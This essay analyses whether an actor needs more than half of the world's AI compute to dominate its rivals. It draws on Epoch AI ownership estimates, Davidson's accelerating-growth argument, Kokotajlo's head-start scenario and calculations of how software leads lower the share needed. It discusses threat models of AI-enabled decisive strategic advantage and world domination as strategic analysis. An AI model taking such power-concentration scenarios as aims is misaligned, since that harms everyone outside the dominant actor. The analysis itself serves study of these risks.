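# Does dominance over rivals need a majority of the world's AI compute?

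## What a compute share measures and what dominance means

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence systems. A handful of American companies own most of it, and most of it is in the United States. Writers on AI strategy worry that one company, state or alliance could gather enough compute to get far more work out of AI than anyone else, and so dominate all its rivals. How large a share of the world's compute would that take?

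Some think dominance requires more than half of the world's AI compute, because only an actor with more compute than everyone else combined can count on outgrowing them. Others think a quarter or a third could be enough if the actor has better software, if attacking is easier than defending, or if the rivals fail to act together. Still others doubt that even a majority is enough without factories, armed forces and political consent. These groups disagree partly because people use "share" and "dominate" in several senses.

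### Counting chips

AI chips vary too much in power for a chip count to measure a country's share of compute. Between 2022 and June 2026, China received about 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of their total computing power. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week* reported these figures in a summary of work by Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces most of the estimates on this subject.

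Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short numbers, widely used in modern AI) that a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

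Peak arithmetic is a crude measure, though. Epoch AI cautions that the conversion works best for training a model, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Running a finished model (inference) depends more on memory and on the links between chips. In November 2026 Epoch published an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents that hold long texts in memory. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's compute by peak arithmetic and about 73% by the new index, according to a Russian news report on the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

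That gap can change whether an owner crosses a threshold. An owner with 35% of the world's H100e, all of it in Blackwell chips, would have about 51% of the world's capacity for running agents. The index is also imperfect. When Epoch tested one Blackwell model on a real workload, the chip delivered about half the calculated throughput. All the ownership and use figures that follow are in H100e, because nobody has published them in a better unit.

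A compute share also depends on which chips are counted. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100e, but chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number running at about 16 million H100e if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two. The same fleet's share is a third larger if the total is 12 million rather than 16 million.

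### Owned, used, and aimed at the frontier

Google owns more AI compute than any other company. At the end of 2025 it had about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nearly 4 million of that was in chips Google designed itself. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. These five "hyperscalers" are the American companies with the largest data centre operations, and all but Meta rent out part of their capacity as cloud services. At the end of November 2026, the latest ownership data were from the fourth quarter of 2025.

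Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute. That figure excludes chips smuggled past American export controls, which are hard to count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the compute China has.

Compute shares also change when chips are counted by location. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs data that 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. An older survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found 75% and 15%, but only among the 500 machines in its dataset. Neither ownership nor location shares include the compute that Chinese developers rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that this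 supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026.

Renting matters even more for the American laboratories. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, owns very little hardware, so its share of the compute owned is close to nothing, but its share of the compute used is much larger. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch used Nvidia's sales mix to work out that this much power would run about 1.7 million H100e. That is 11% of the 16 million chips in operation or 14% of the 12 million, which gives Epoch's estimate of 10 to 15%. A second method, in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), starts from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and gives 1.64 million H100e. The two methods use different inputs, so their close agreement is good evidence for the figure.

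In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) extended the exercise to the five developers that Epoch believes have the most compute. The first two columns of numbers below are Epoch's. The last two are calculated from its medians, using 16 million H100e as the world's running total.

| Developer | Compute used, Dec 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Share of all running compute | Share of the five's total |
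|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | 10% |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. DeepMind's is wide because Google does not say how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory, cloud customers and other products. Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the running total. That share rises to about half if installation takes two quarters, so Epoch is right to say only that the five "probably" used less than half of the world's compute.

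The rest of the compute has several uses. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that pay for Google's own Gemini models. Much of the remainder runs recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts and advertisements a person sees. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, but outside estimates from mid-2025 had recommender systems using roughly half of Meta's compute. Smaller developers, users of freely downloadable models, and work on images, biology and robotics also use some of the rest.

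A minority of the world's compute can be the largest part of what goes to frontier AI, meaning the research, training and running of the most capable general models. OpenAI's 11% of the world's compute was 28% of what the five leading developers used. If the five's total had stayed at 6.1 million H100e, a laboratory with a fifth of the world's compute would have used more than half of that total. The phrases "20% of the world's compute" and "most of the compute at the frontier" may therefore describe the same machines, although an argument can sound absurd with the first phrase and reasonable with the second.

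The 28% is somewhat high as a share of all frontier work because the five exclude the Chinese laboratories and the compute Microsoft and Amazon use for their own models. Epoch also acknowledges that it cannot cleanly separate frontier AI from other uses. It is unclear whether to count compute as Microsoft's or OpenAI's when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Such counting choices could move the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25%.

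A bigger weakness of the frontier share is that it depends on how owners currently use their machines, which they can change. Google had around 4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and DeepMind used about 1.6 million. If Google took back everything it rents out and switched off its recommender systems, DeepMind's share of the world's compute would rise from 10% to 25%, and Anthropic, which rents from Google, would lose compute. That would be ruinous for Google's business, and its contracts are an obstacle. But owners have a kind of control over their machines that tenants lack, so in a struggle for dominance the share a company owns could matter more than the share it uses.

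Compute changes hands quickly even without a crisis. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, yet Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its user. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a reported $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The December 2025 table therefore probably understates Anthropic's current position.

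Epoch's May newsletter includes a naive illustration of where such growth leads. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster each year than the world does, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. The chip industry would have to keep up, and Epoch doubts that it can without an enormous rise in investment. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, goes further and expects the two to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, as 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* reports. He bases this on newer chips doing three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so that half of the new capacity outweighs everything already installed. This is one analyst's projection, and the two companies are competitors, so adding their shares together makes sense only if they merge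 or conspire.

### What dominance means

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the strongest kind of dominance a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one when its lead, in technology and otherwise, is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that people who want the United States to race for powerful AI describe much the same thing in milder terms. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, of "decisive economic and military advantage".

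A country can be much stronger than a rival without dominating it. Mateusz points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to impose the governments it wanted. A lead might let a country win a war with heavy losses, or negotiate better terms, and still leave it far short of Bostrom's standard. Mateusz also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have violently turned away every attempt at contact. This example is weaker, as the essay half concedes, because no modern state has much to gain there. A navy could easily overrun the island if its government did not care how many islanders died. Still, the example shows that dominance could mean either the power to destroy a rival or the power to govern it without unacceptable losses. "Complete world domination" suggests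 the second, which is much harder to get.

Many discussions of compute concern a smaller goal than Bostrom's. Four goals are worth distinguishing, because each requires comparing an actor's share with something different.

Denial means stopping a rival from becoming dominant without becoming dominant oneself. Suppose that some share of the world's compute, *t*, is enough for dominance. An actor that holds more than 1 − *t* leaves too little for anyone else to reach *t*. If dominance takes more than half, holding half guarantees that no rival can achieve it. If a third is enough, the guarantee takes more than two thirds, so an actor needs more compute to rule out dominance when dominance itself takes less. In practice a denier seldom needs a guarantee, because other parties hold much of the remaining compute and a state can also block a rival with export bans, sabotage or the threat of war.

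Dominance over a single rival depends on the ratio between the two sides' compute, not on the world total. At the end of 2025, Google had a quarter of the world's compute, about five times what all Chinese companies together owned. Including the median estimate for smuggled chips would bring China to about 2 million H100e and lower the ratio to two and a half. Either way, a minority holder can have several times the compute of a particular opponent. The ratio doesn't establish whether that lead is enough for dominance, and it excludes the compute of anyone who might come to the opponent's aid.

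Bostrom uses dominance to mean dominance over all rivals combined, and the figure of one half comes from this definition. If an actor's share is *s*, its rivals hold 1 − *s*, and *s* is larger than 1 − *s* only when it is above one half. The comparison assumes that the holder of *s* is a single actor, that chips are equally productive in everyone's hands, and that the rivals form a bloc, a group that pools its resources and acts together. The United States has received 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 and does not dominate the world in Bostrom's sense. This is poor evidence against the majority argument, because the chips belong mostly to competing companies and because present AI may be much weaker than the AI the argument concerns. But a national share divided among competing companies cannot be used as *s* as if a single actor controlled it.

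For control within one country, the relevant total changes again, to that country's compute. If China holds about 10% of the world's compute, a Chinese company with 2% would have about a fifth of China's. Google's quarter of the world's compute would be about 35% of the American total if all of it were in the United States, though some is abroad. An actor could therefore be very strong at home with a small share of the world's compute. Compute share is also least informative about control within a country, because the army, police, courts and voters who could stop a company or faction from taking over own hardly any AI chips.

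## The argument that dominance needs more than half

The most developed case for a threshold of one half concerns economic output and hardly involves chips. Tom Davidson made it in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He asked whether the country that leads in AI could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He called the essay speculative and its conclusions tentative.

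### Why the larger economy pulls away

National economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, doubling about every 30 years. Economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative sizes. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at 3% a year, the ratio will still be eight to one in a century.

Davidson expects AI to break this pattern. Today a country can use its output to build machines but not workers, so it eventually runs short of people to operate the machines. Once AI and robots can do all cognitive and physical work, a country can turn output into labour too. More labour produces more output, which can be turned into still more labour, and some of the output goes into research that raises productivity. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.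 If they are right, shares of world output stay roughly where they are and a majority gives no special advantage.

To show what accelerating growth would do, Davidson uses this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size drives growth. At any moment the growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The denominator reaches zero and output becomes infinite at t = 1/(kY0), a limit time that comes earlier for a larger economy. No real economy can have infinite output, so the equation can apply only before this time, until limits on resources or technology stop the acceleration.

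Suppose one economy starts with 60 units of output and another with 40, and the two don't trade. The larger economy's limit time is 1/(60k). Halfway to that time, the denominator in its output formula has fallen to one half, so its output is 120. The smaller economy's denominator has fallen only to two thirds, so its output is 60. The larger economy's share of total output has risen from 60% to about 67%. At four fifths of the limit time its share is about 78%, and at 99% it is about 98%.

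The table below gives the results of the same calculation for other starting points. Each row shows the first-named side's share, and the columns show how close the larger side is to its own limit time.

| Starting outputs | Halfway | Four fifths | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 against 40 | 67% | 78% | 98% |
| 51 against 49 | 52% | 55% | 84% |
| 25 against 75 | 17% | 8% | 0.5% |

Most of the change comes very late. If the economy of 60 starts out growing at 3% a year, its limit time is 33 years away. Halfway there, it grows at 6% a year. 99% of the way there, it grows at 300% a year, doubling about every 12 weeks.

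Davidson points out that an economy 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead of it at today's 3% growth. If both follow the same growth path, the smaller one stays 14 years behind, but the ratio between them increases as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lag is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times larger and has more than 99% of their combined output. The argument therefore depends on growth becoming extremely fast, with output doubling every couple of years or sooner. Davidson thinks that, near the limits of technology, output could double in weeks.

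### Why the line falls at one half

Without trade, the largest economy would outgrow all others under the equation, whatever its share of world output. The United States has the largest share, at about 25%. But countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy. If the other 75% formed a trading bloc that excluded the United States, the bloc would be the larger economy and would grow faster. By the bloc's limit time, the American economy would have grown by only half, from 25% to 37.5% of today's world output.

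The economy of 25 loses this contest only because the others combine. If the remaining 75 were instead split into five economies of 15 that didn't trade, the economy of 25 would pass half of world output five sixths of the way to its own limit time, and its share would keep growing.

An economy with more than half is safe from any combination of rivals, because everyone else put together is still smaller. It can refuse to trade and still outgrow them, so if it does trade, it can accept only deals that keep it on course to outgrow its partners. A country with a quarter cannot credibly threaten to refuse trade, because doing so would shrink its share towards zero.

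In the Forethought essay, Davidson doubts that a country with less than half could get past half by striking deals with the members of the bloc one at a time. He argues that the country's position without a deal is too weak, and that the natural bargain would split the gains so that everyone's share stays the same. He adds that the United States has not gained a majority of world output through trade in the past hundred years.

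The middle row of the table shows that a bare majority is worth little by itself. An economy that starts with 51% always grows faster than its rival, but its share is still only 55% when it is growing five times as fast as it did at the start. If growth levelled off there, it would be far from dominating the other 45%. An economy with more than half widens its lead, but how far depends on the size of its majority and on how long growth keeps accelerating.

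Davidson sets other conditions. No country makes everything it needs, so a country that held a majority and cut off trade would have to accept a temporary fall in output. It would also have to stop its technology from reaching rivals, which he considers the most serious obstacle.

The lead could also be temporary. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, its growth would stop and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries claimed the solar system in proportion to their output, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of it, which would lock in its lead without enlarging it. He leaves open whether such a country could grab more than 90%.

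### Who could reach a majority

No single country produces half of the world's output, but Davidson finds it plausible that the leader in AI will. He cites the precedent of Britain, whose share of world output rose about eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States now produces a third as much as the rest of the world combined. Multiplying its output by eight, with the rest of the world's unchanged, would give it about 73% of the total. China produces a quarter as much as the rest of the world, and the same multiplication would give it two thirds.

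The comparison with Britain is weak support. Britain's rise took four centuries and still left it with less than a tenth of the world's output. Growing from 25% to 73% also differs from growing from 1% to 8%, because it would make most other economies relatively insignificant and give the rest of the world a strong motive to resist. Britain's rise does show that a technological lead can raise a country's share several times over.

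A bloc would be closer to a majority than any single country. The Forethought essay gives the United States about 25% of world output, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%, for a total of 50.5%. Davidson concludes that the United States and its allies already have a majority, but they would lose it if any one member left, even Australia.

### From output to compute

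A country's share of the world's compute can be far from its share of world output. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the American share of computing performance at about three quarters, which is three times the American share of output. China's share of performance is lower than its roughly 20% share of output. So if the threshold for dominance is half of the world's compute, the United States as a whole is well past it, but if the threshold is half of world output, the country is only halfway there.

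Davidson's argument applies to compute only under further assumptions. AI would have to do nearly all the work that drives growth, the amount of work it did would have to be proportional to the number of chips running it, and each chip would have to be equally productive whoever owned it. An actor's compute would also have to produce more compute, either because its AI designed and built new chips or because the AI earned the money to buy them. Even the largest owners of compute now depend on other companies' factories for new chips.

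Growth in compute would also have to speed up with size. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that, as a guess, ten times as much compute might make AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times as much about ten times faster. This implies that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. An actor with 60% of the world's compute has 1.5 times as much as rivals with 40%, but would do research only about 1.2 times as fast. With 75% against 25%, it would be about 1.7 times as fast. The larger side still moves faster, so if compute growth sped up with size in the same way, the threshold would stay at one half, but the lead would take longer to build up.

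The assumption that rivals will combine is harder to defend for compute than for trade. Countries trade because each deal profits the companies that make it, without anyone having to plan a bloc. To pool compute, rival AI companies would have to share the models and research they compete on. If they didn't, the holder of a large minority would face several smaller rivals rather than one larger one, and there would be no reason to set the threshold at one half.

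### The precedent objection

Even a secure majority might hesitate to use its advantage. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If the winners kept forming the smallest possible majority, 14 would be left after the next round, then eight, five, three and two. Anyone invited to join the original 51 should be able to foresee that most members would end up among the losers, so they might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody.

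Davidson gives four replies. The members of a bloc might simply accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, although a successful coup makes the next one more likely. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, and reasonably expect that no faction will find an equally strong reason to split off. AI might let them commit credibly to never dividing again. And if the majority belongs to a single country, its government can stop 51% of the economy from breaking away from the other 49%.

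Davidson finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing. The government reply works well only for a country that has a majority by itself, and no country does. The existing majority belongs to the United States and its allies, who have no common government, so their case rests mostly on shared ideology. Davidson says that forcing other democracies out of trade, which would make everyone poorer, would conflict with values that many Americans hold. He thinks democracies might still form a bloc against authoritarian countries, and he regards export controls on AI chips as a first step.

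The objection leaves the threshold at one half, because it concerns only whether an actor with a majority of the compute would use its position. An actor without internal factions, such as a small group that had seized control of a country, would have little reason to worry about the precedent.

### A head start instead of a majority

In Davidson's contest between 25 and 75, everyone gets the new AI at the same moment. Kokotajlo replied that this leaves out the most important thing, and that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world under two conditions. First, it would need a sizeable head start in the software feedback loop, in which AI improves the software used to make better AI, without extra chips. He thought a lead of years would certainly be enough, and months might be. Second, the rest of the world would have to refrain from attacking it or imposing a very strong embargo.

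Kokotajlo's example was Israel with a six-month lead in AI. It would sell software, medicines and entertainment abroad and spend the income on raw materials and labour to build robots and factories that could produce more of themselves. By the time others had comparable AI, Israel would have more than half of the world's economy, or at least of the part useful for further growth, and could cut everyone else off. He at first gave Israel 5% of the world's compute and the United States more than ten times as much. He withdrew that version because he thought the United States would use its compute to catch up quickly, and instead simply assumed that the Americans were six months behind. So even the strongest advocate of the view that a small nation could dominate thinks a large disadvantage in compute could wipe out its head start.

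Kokotajlo's scenario still requires the small nation to reach one half, but it can do so during its head start, whereas Davidson's version requires it to have half at the beginning. We can therefore calculate how much growth the head start must provide.

If the rest of the world's economy stays at 75, an economy of 25 must more than triple to overtake it before the others start growing. A holder of one third must more than double, and a holder of 5% must grow more than 19-fold. In Davidson's equation, an economy triples two thirds of the way to its limit time. A holder of one quarter would therefore need a head start of 22 years if its growth started at 3% a year, or eight months if it started at 100% a year. With the same k as in the 100% case, an economy of 5 would start growing at only 20% a year and would need almost five years.

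A six-month lead is therefore enough for an actor with a quarter share only if its growth starts at about 133% a year, doubling roughly every six months, and then accelerates. Davidson agreed that a country could outgrow the world if it had more than half of the world's physical capital, valued by its usefulness to the new economy, within six months of the end of its software feedback loop. But he thought it was hard to know whether factories and robots would double in less than three months that early. Kokotajlo expects much faster industrial growth, which accounts for most of their disagreement about whether a small nation could win.

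The condition about attack and embargo is hard to meet. Throughout the head start, the rest of the world would still have most of the output and raw materials, and an obvious reason to stop selling them to a country that was about to make it irrelevant. Kokotajlo thinks an embargo might not work, since that depends on how much industry and material the country needs to get started. Many governments would also have to agree on an embargo within months, which is far from certain.

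A lasting difference in growth rates could have the same effect as a head start. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years the United States is nine times larger relative to China than it was at the start. The same difference would take a country with a quarter of world output past one half in about five years. Better policy, better technology or a greater willingness to invest could produce such a difference. Davidson's threshold of one half holds only as long as size is the main reason one economy grows faster than another.

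### Published danger lines

Nobody appears to have argued in print that an actor becomes dangerous at exactly half of the world's compute. That threshold follows from Davidson's argument if compute stands in for output, but he didn't propose it as a limit on compute. The best-known recent plan for preventing AI dominance relies on other measures.

That plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July (Axios, *First look*, 2026). It is a recommendation in the form of a story, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. In the story, the United States leads China in AI in 2029 and has "a significant advantage in compute which will compound the lead". This is close to Davidson's idea that an advantage helps produce a larger one, but the passage compares two countries and gives no threshold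 for a share of the world's compute.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the danger is monopoly. He wants several countries to have companies at the frontier of AI, because if all of those companies were in one country, its government could nationalise them and put every leading system under one person's control. A rule based on the number of independent holders could give a different result from one based on shares of compute. If five American companies each had 10% of the world's compute, each would be far below half, yet on Kokotajlo's view a single government decision could turn them into a monopoly.

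Some proposals do mention half of the world's compute, but as a source of protection and bargaining power. An early version of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, argued that if a continent had 50% of the world's compute, companies and countries would hesitate to cut off its access. The forecast expected Europe to host only 3–5% by the end of the decade, against about 70% in the United States. A later version replaced the 50% with "a meaningful share".

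The smallest share of the world's compute that anyone treats as a danger is well under 1%. Under the plan in *AI 2040*, inspectors would track down about 98.5% of existing chips, and Astral Codex Ten considers what might happen if China hid the other 1.5% of its own. If China has a tenth of the world's compute, that would be 0.15% of the total. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage while everyone else held back, which is one reason the plan doesn't delay superintelligence for longer.

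## How a software lead changes the share needed

The threshold of one half applies when every chip is equally productive, whoever uses it. In practice, one developer's algorithms and models can get several times as much out of a chip as another's. That ratio is the software lead, e. If an actor's software gets three times as much out of each chip as its rivals' software, e is 3.

Suppose the world has 100 identical chips and one actor has 25 of them. If its e is 3, its 25 chips do as much work as 75 chips in its rivals' hands, and 75 is exactly what the rivals have. In general, an actor with compute share s does work in proportion to se, and its rivals do work in proportion to 1 − s. The actor's effective share is its part of the total:

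effective share = se / (se + 1 − s)

An actor with a share s of the world's compute matches all its rivals combined when se = 1 − s, so the software lead it needs is e = (1 − s)/s. With a third of the world's compute it needs a lead of 2, with a quarter 3, and with a tenth 9. Equivalently, an actor with a lead of e needs a compute share of 1/(1 + e).

The formula takes the share of compute a developer uses, even if others own the chips, because its software lead applies to every chip it runs its models on. OpenAI used about 11% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, so to match everyone else combined, it would have needed to get about eight times as much out of each chip as they did. OpenAI used 28% of the compute used by the five leading developers, so it would have needed to get 2.6 times as much out of each chip to match the other four combined.

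Rivals who pooled their compute would presumably also share their best software, so the actor's lead should be measured against the rival with the best software. Suppose the actor with 25 chips faces one close rival, with 25 chips and software 1.2 times worse, and several weak ones, with 50 chips between them and software three times worse. If the rivals don't share software, the actor's effective share is 40%. If they all adopt the close rival's software, it is 29%.

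### How fast software improves

Analysts usually express a developer's lead in months. Converting months into e requires a yearly rate of progress. If software efficiency multiplies by r each year, and the rivals follow the leader's path t years behind, then e = r^t. The table applies this formula to several rates. The last column gives the compute share that an actor with a four-month lead would need to match everyone else.

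| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lead needed with a third of compute | Lead needed with a quarter | Lead needed with a tenth | Share needed with a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 19 months | 38 months | 44% |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 41% |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 7.4 months | 14.7 months | 35% |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 5.7 months | 11.5 months | 32% |
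| 50 times | 2.1 months | 3.4 months | 6.7 months | 21% |

If software efficiency triples each year, a four-month lead multiplies an actor's effective compute by about 1.44, which lowers the share it needs to match the rest of the world from 50% to about 41%. If efficiency grows 50-fold each year, the same lead lowers the share to about 21%. The result depends heavily on the growth rate, and estimates of that rate vary widely.

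Researchers usually measure the rate of software progress by how much less compute it takes each year to train a model of the same ability. A developer that needs a third as much as before has in effect tripled its compute. The lower estimates are around three or four times a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a gain of two to six times, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources, including Dario Amodei, with estimates between about three and four.

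*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a higher central estimate, a sixfold gain a year. It combines measures of models' abilities with their training compute and release dates. With training compute held constant, ability rose by about 0.3 units a year on the paper's scale, the same increase that six times the compute would have produced. Estimates for different model families ranged from no gain to 50-fold a year. The central estimate for models with the best algorithms of their time was ninefold.

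Anson Ho reviewed published estimates of algorithmic progress in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and settled on ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between two and 50. He added that his answer might change from day to day. The highest recent estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper tracks models that reached an existing level of ability with less compute than any earlier model.

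A catch-up rate like MIRI's is the wrong one to use for an actor trying to stay ahead. Developers who are behind can greatly reduce the compute they need through distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger model's answers. The leader has no stronger model to learn from, and Ho points out that distillation doesn't take developers past the abilities that already exist.

All the estimates rely on little data, partly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for training. Ho illustrates the problem with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives an implausible efficiency gain of five times a month, or more than 200 million times a year. Ho also criticises one of his own earlier models for assuming that every laboratory has equally good software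 at any moment, which means assuming that e is always 1.

Part of the measured gain may come from using more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. In training runs of 10^15 operations, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result. In runs 30 times larger, it needed 26 times less. If the gain grows that way at every scale, an actor with a third as much training compute as its rivals would get a bit over a third less benefit from the same invention. That assumption is very uncertain, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the largest real training runs use hundreds of millions of times more. But if the paper is right, a laboratory can be a year ahead in ideas and have too little compute to benefit fully from them.

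Progress may also be speeding up. According to Globaia, a website that summarised the work, the testing organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR acknowledged that the estimate relied heavily on its own judgement. If software progress at the frontier doubled in speed, a tripling each year would become a ninefold gain, and a four-month lead would lower the share needed to about 32% for as long as it lasted.

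### Differences between developers

A yearly rate describes how the whole field improves, whereas e compares developers at the same moment. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare developers this way. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses a regression to split each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test on many subjects, into the effects of training compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to the model.

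Ten times as much training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by 0.79, so any other advantage can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. If a developer's models score 0.79 higher than their compute and release date predict, the developer is getting ten times as much out of its compute as the small developers in the study's comparison group.

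By this measure, improvements that all developers shared made compute 7.5 times more productive between the study's earliest and latest periods. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. The most efficient developer was 61 times as efficient as the least efficient. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, one near the top of the range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom.

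Under the effective-share formula, a 61-fold software lead would let an actor with 1.6% of the world's compute match everyone else combined, and Microsoft was clearly not in that position. The largest gaps appear among small models, where techniques like distillation work best. These gaps show that some companies are very good at making cheap models, but not that they could outdo the rest of the world at the frontier.

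Compute mattered far more at the frontier. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30% after a correction for guessing, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% with nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. In log-odds, the improvement was 2.5. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two developers 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. The study attributes 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute. It therefore concludes that a firm or country probably could not sustain dominance in AI without better access to compute than its rivals, and that software advantages mostly help developers make smaller models that come close to the best ones.

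This is weaker evidence against a minority holder than it seems, because the 5,000-fold growth took place over time and the leading developers all scaled up. At any one time, an actor with a quarter of the world's compute faces rivals who together have three times as much. A software advantage could make up for that threefold gap even if it were tiny compared with 5,000-fold.

The formula depends on the gap between the leading developers, which the study doesn't measure well. The study's coefficients imply that Google was about six times as efficient as the small developers, Anthropic nine, OpenAI ten and xAI (now SpaceXAI) 13. The widest gap among these four is about twofold, enough to give dominance to an actor with a third of the world's compute but not to one with a quarter. In a separate regression on 61 large models, the gap between Google and xAI is more than sixfold. The margins of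 error for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are also so wide that the main regression can't show that any of them was more efficient than a small developer.

Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while doing so. When they added ten reasoning models as a check, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still most of it. They relied on outside estimates of training compute for the large proprietary models, but dropping those estimates didn't change the overall pattern.

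An actor with a tenth of the world's compute would need a ninefold software lead, which looks out of reach. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho argues that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference through efficiency. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, so those with more can test more ideas, and they also pay more for researchers. Most major inventions in language models came from Google and OpenAI.

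Copying helps both sides. Ho considers distillation the best hope for laboratories short of compute, and guesses that it makes their compute go several times further. But distillation only helps them follow a leader, and the actor with a tenth of the compute has to be ahead to dominate its rivals. Ho does not rule out a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models.

### How far behind the followers are

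The best-measured lag is between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. Its earlier estimate, covering 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

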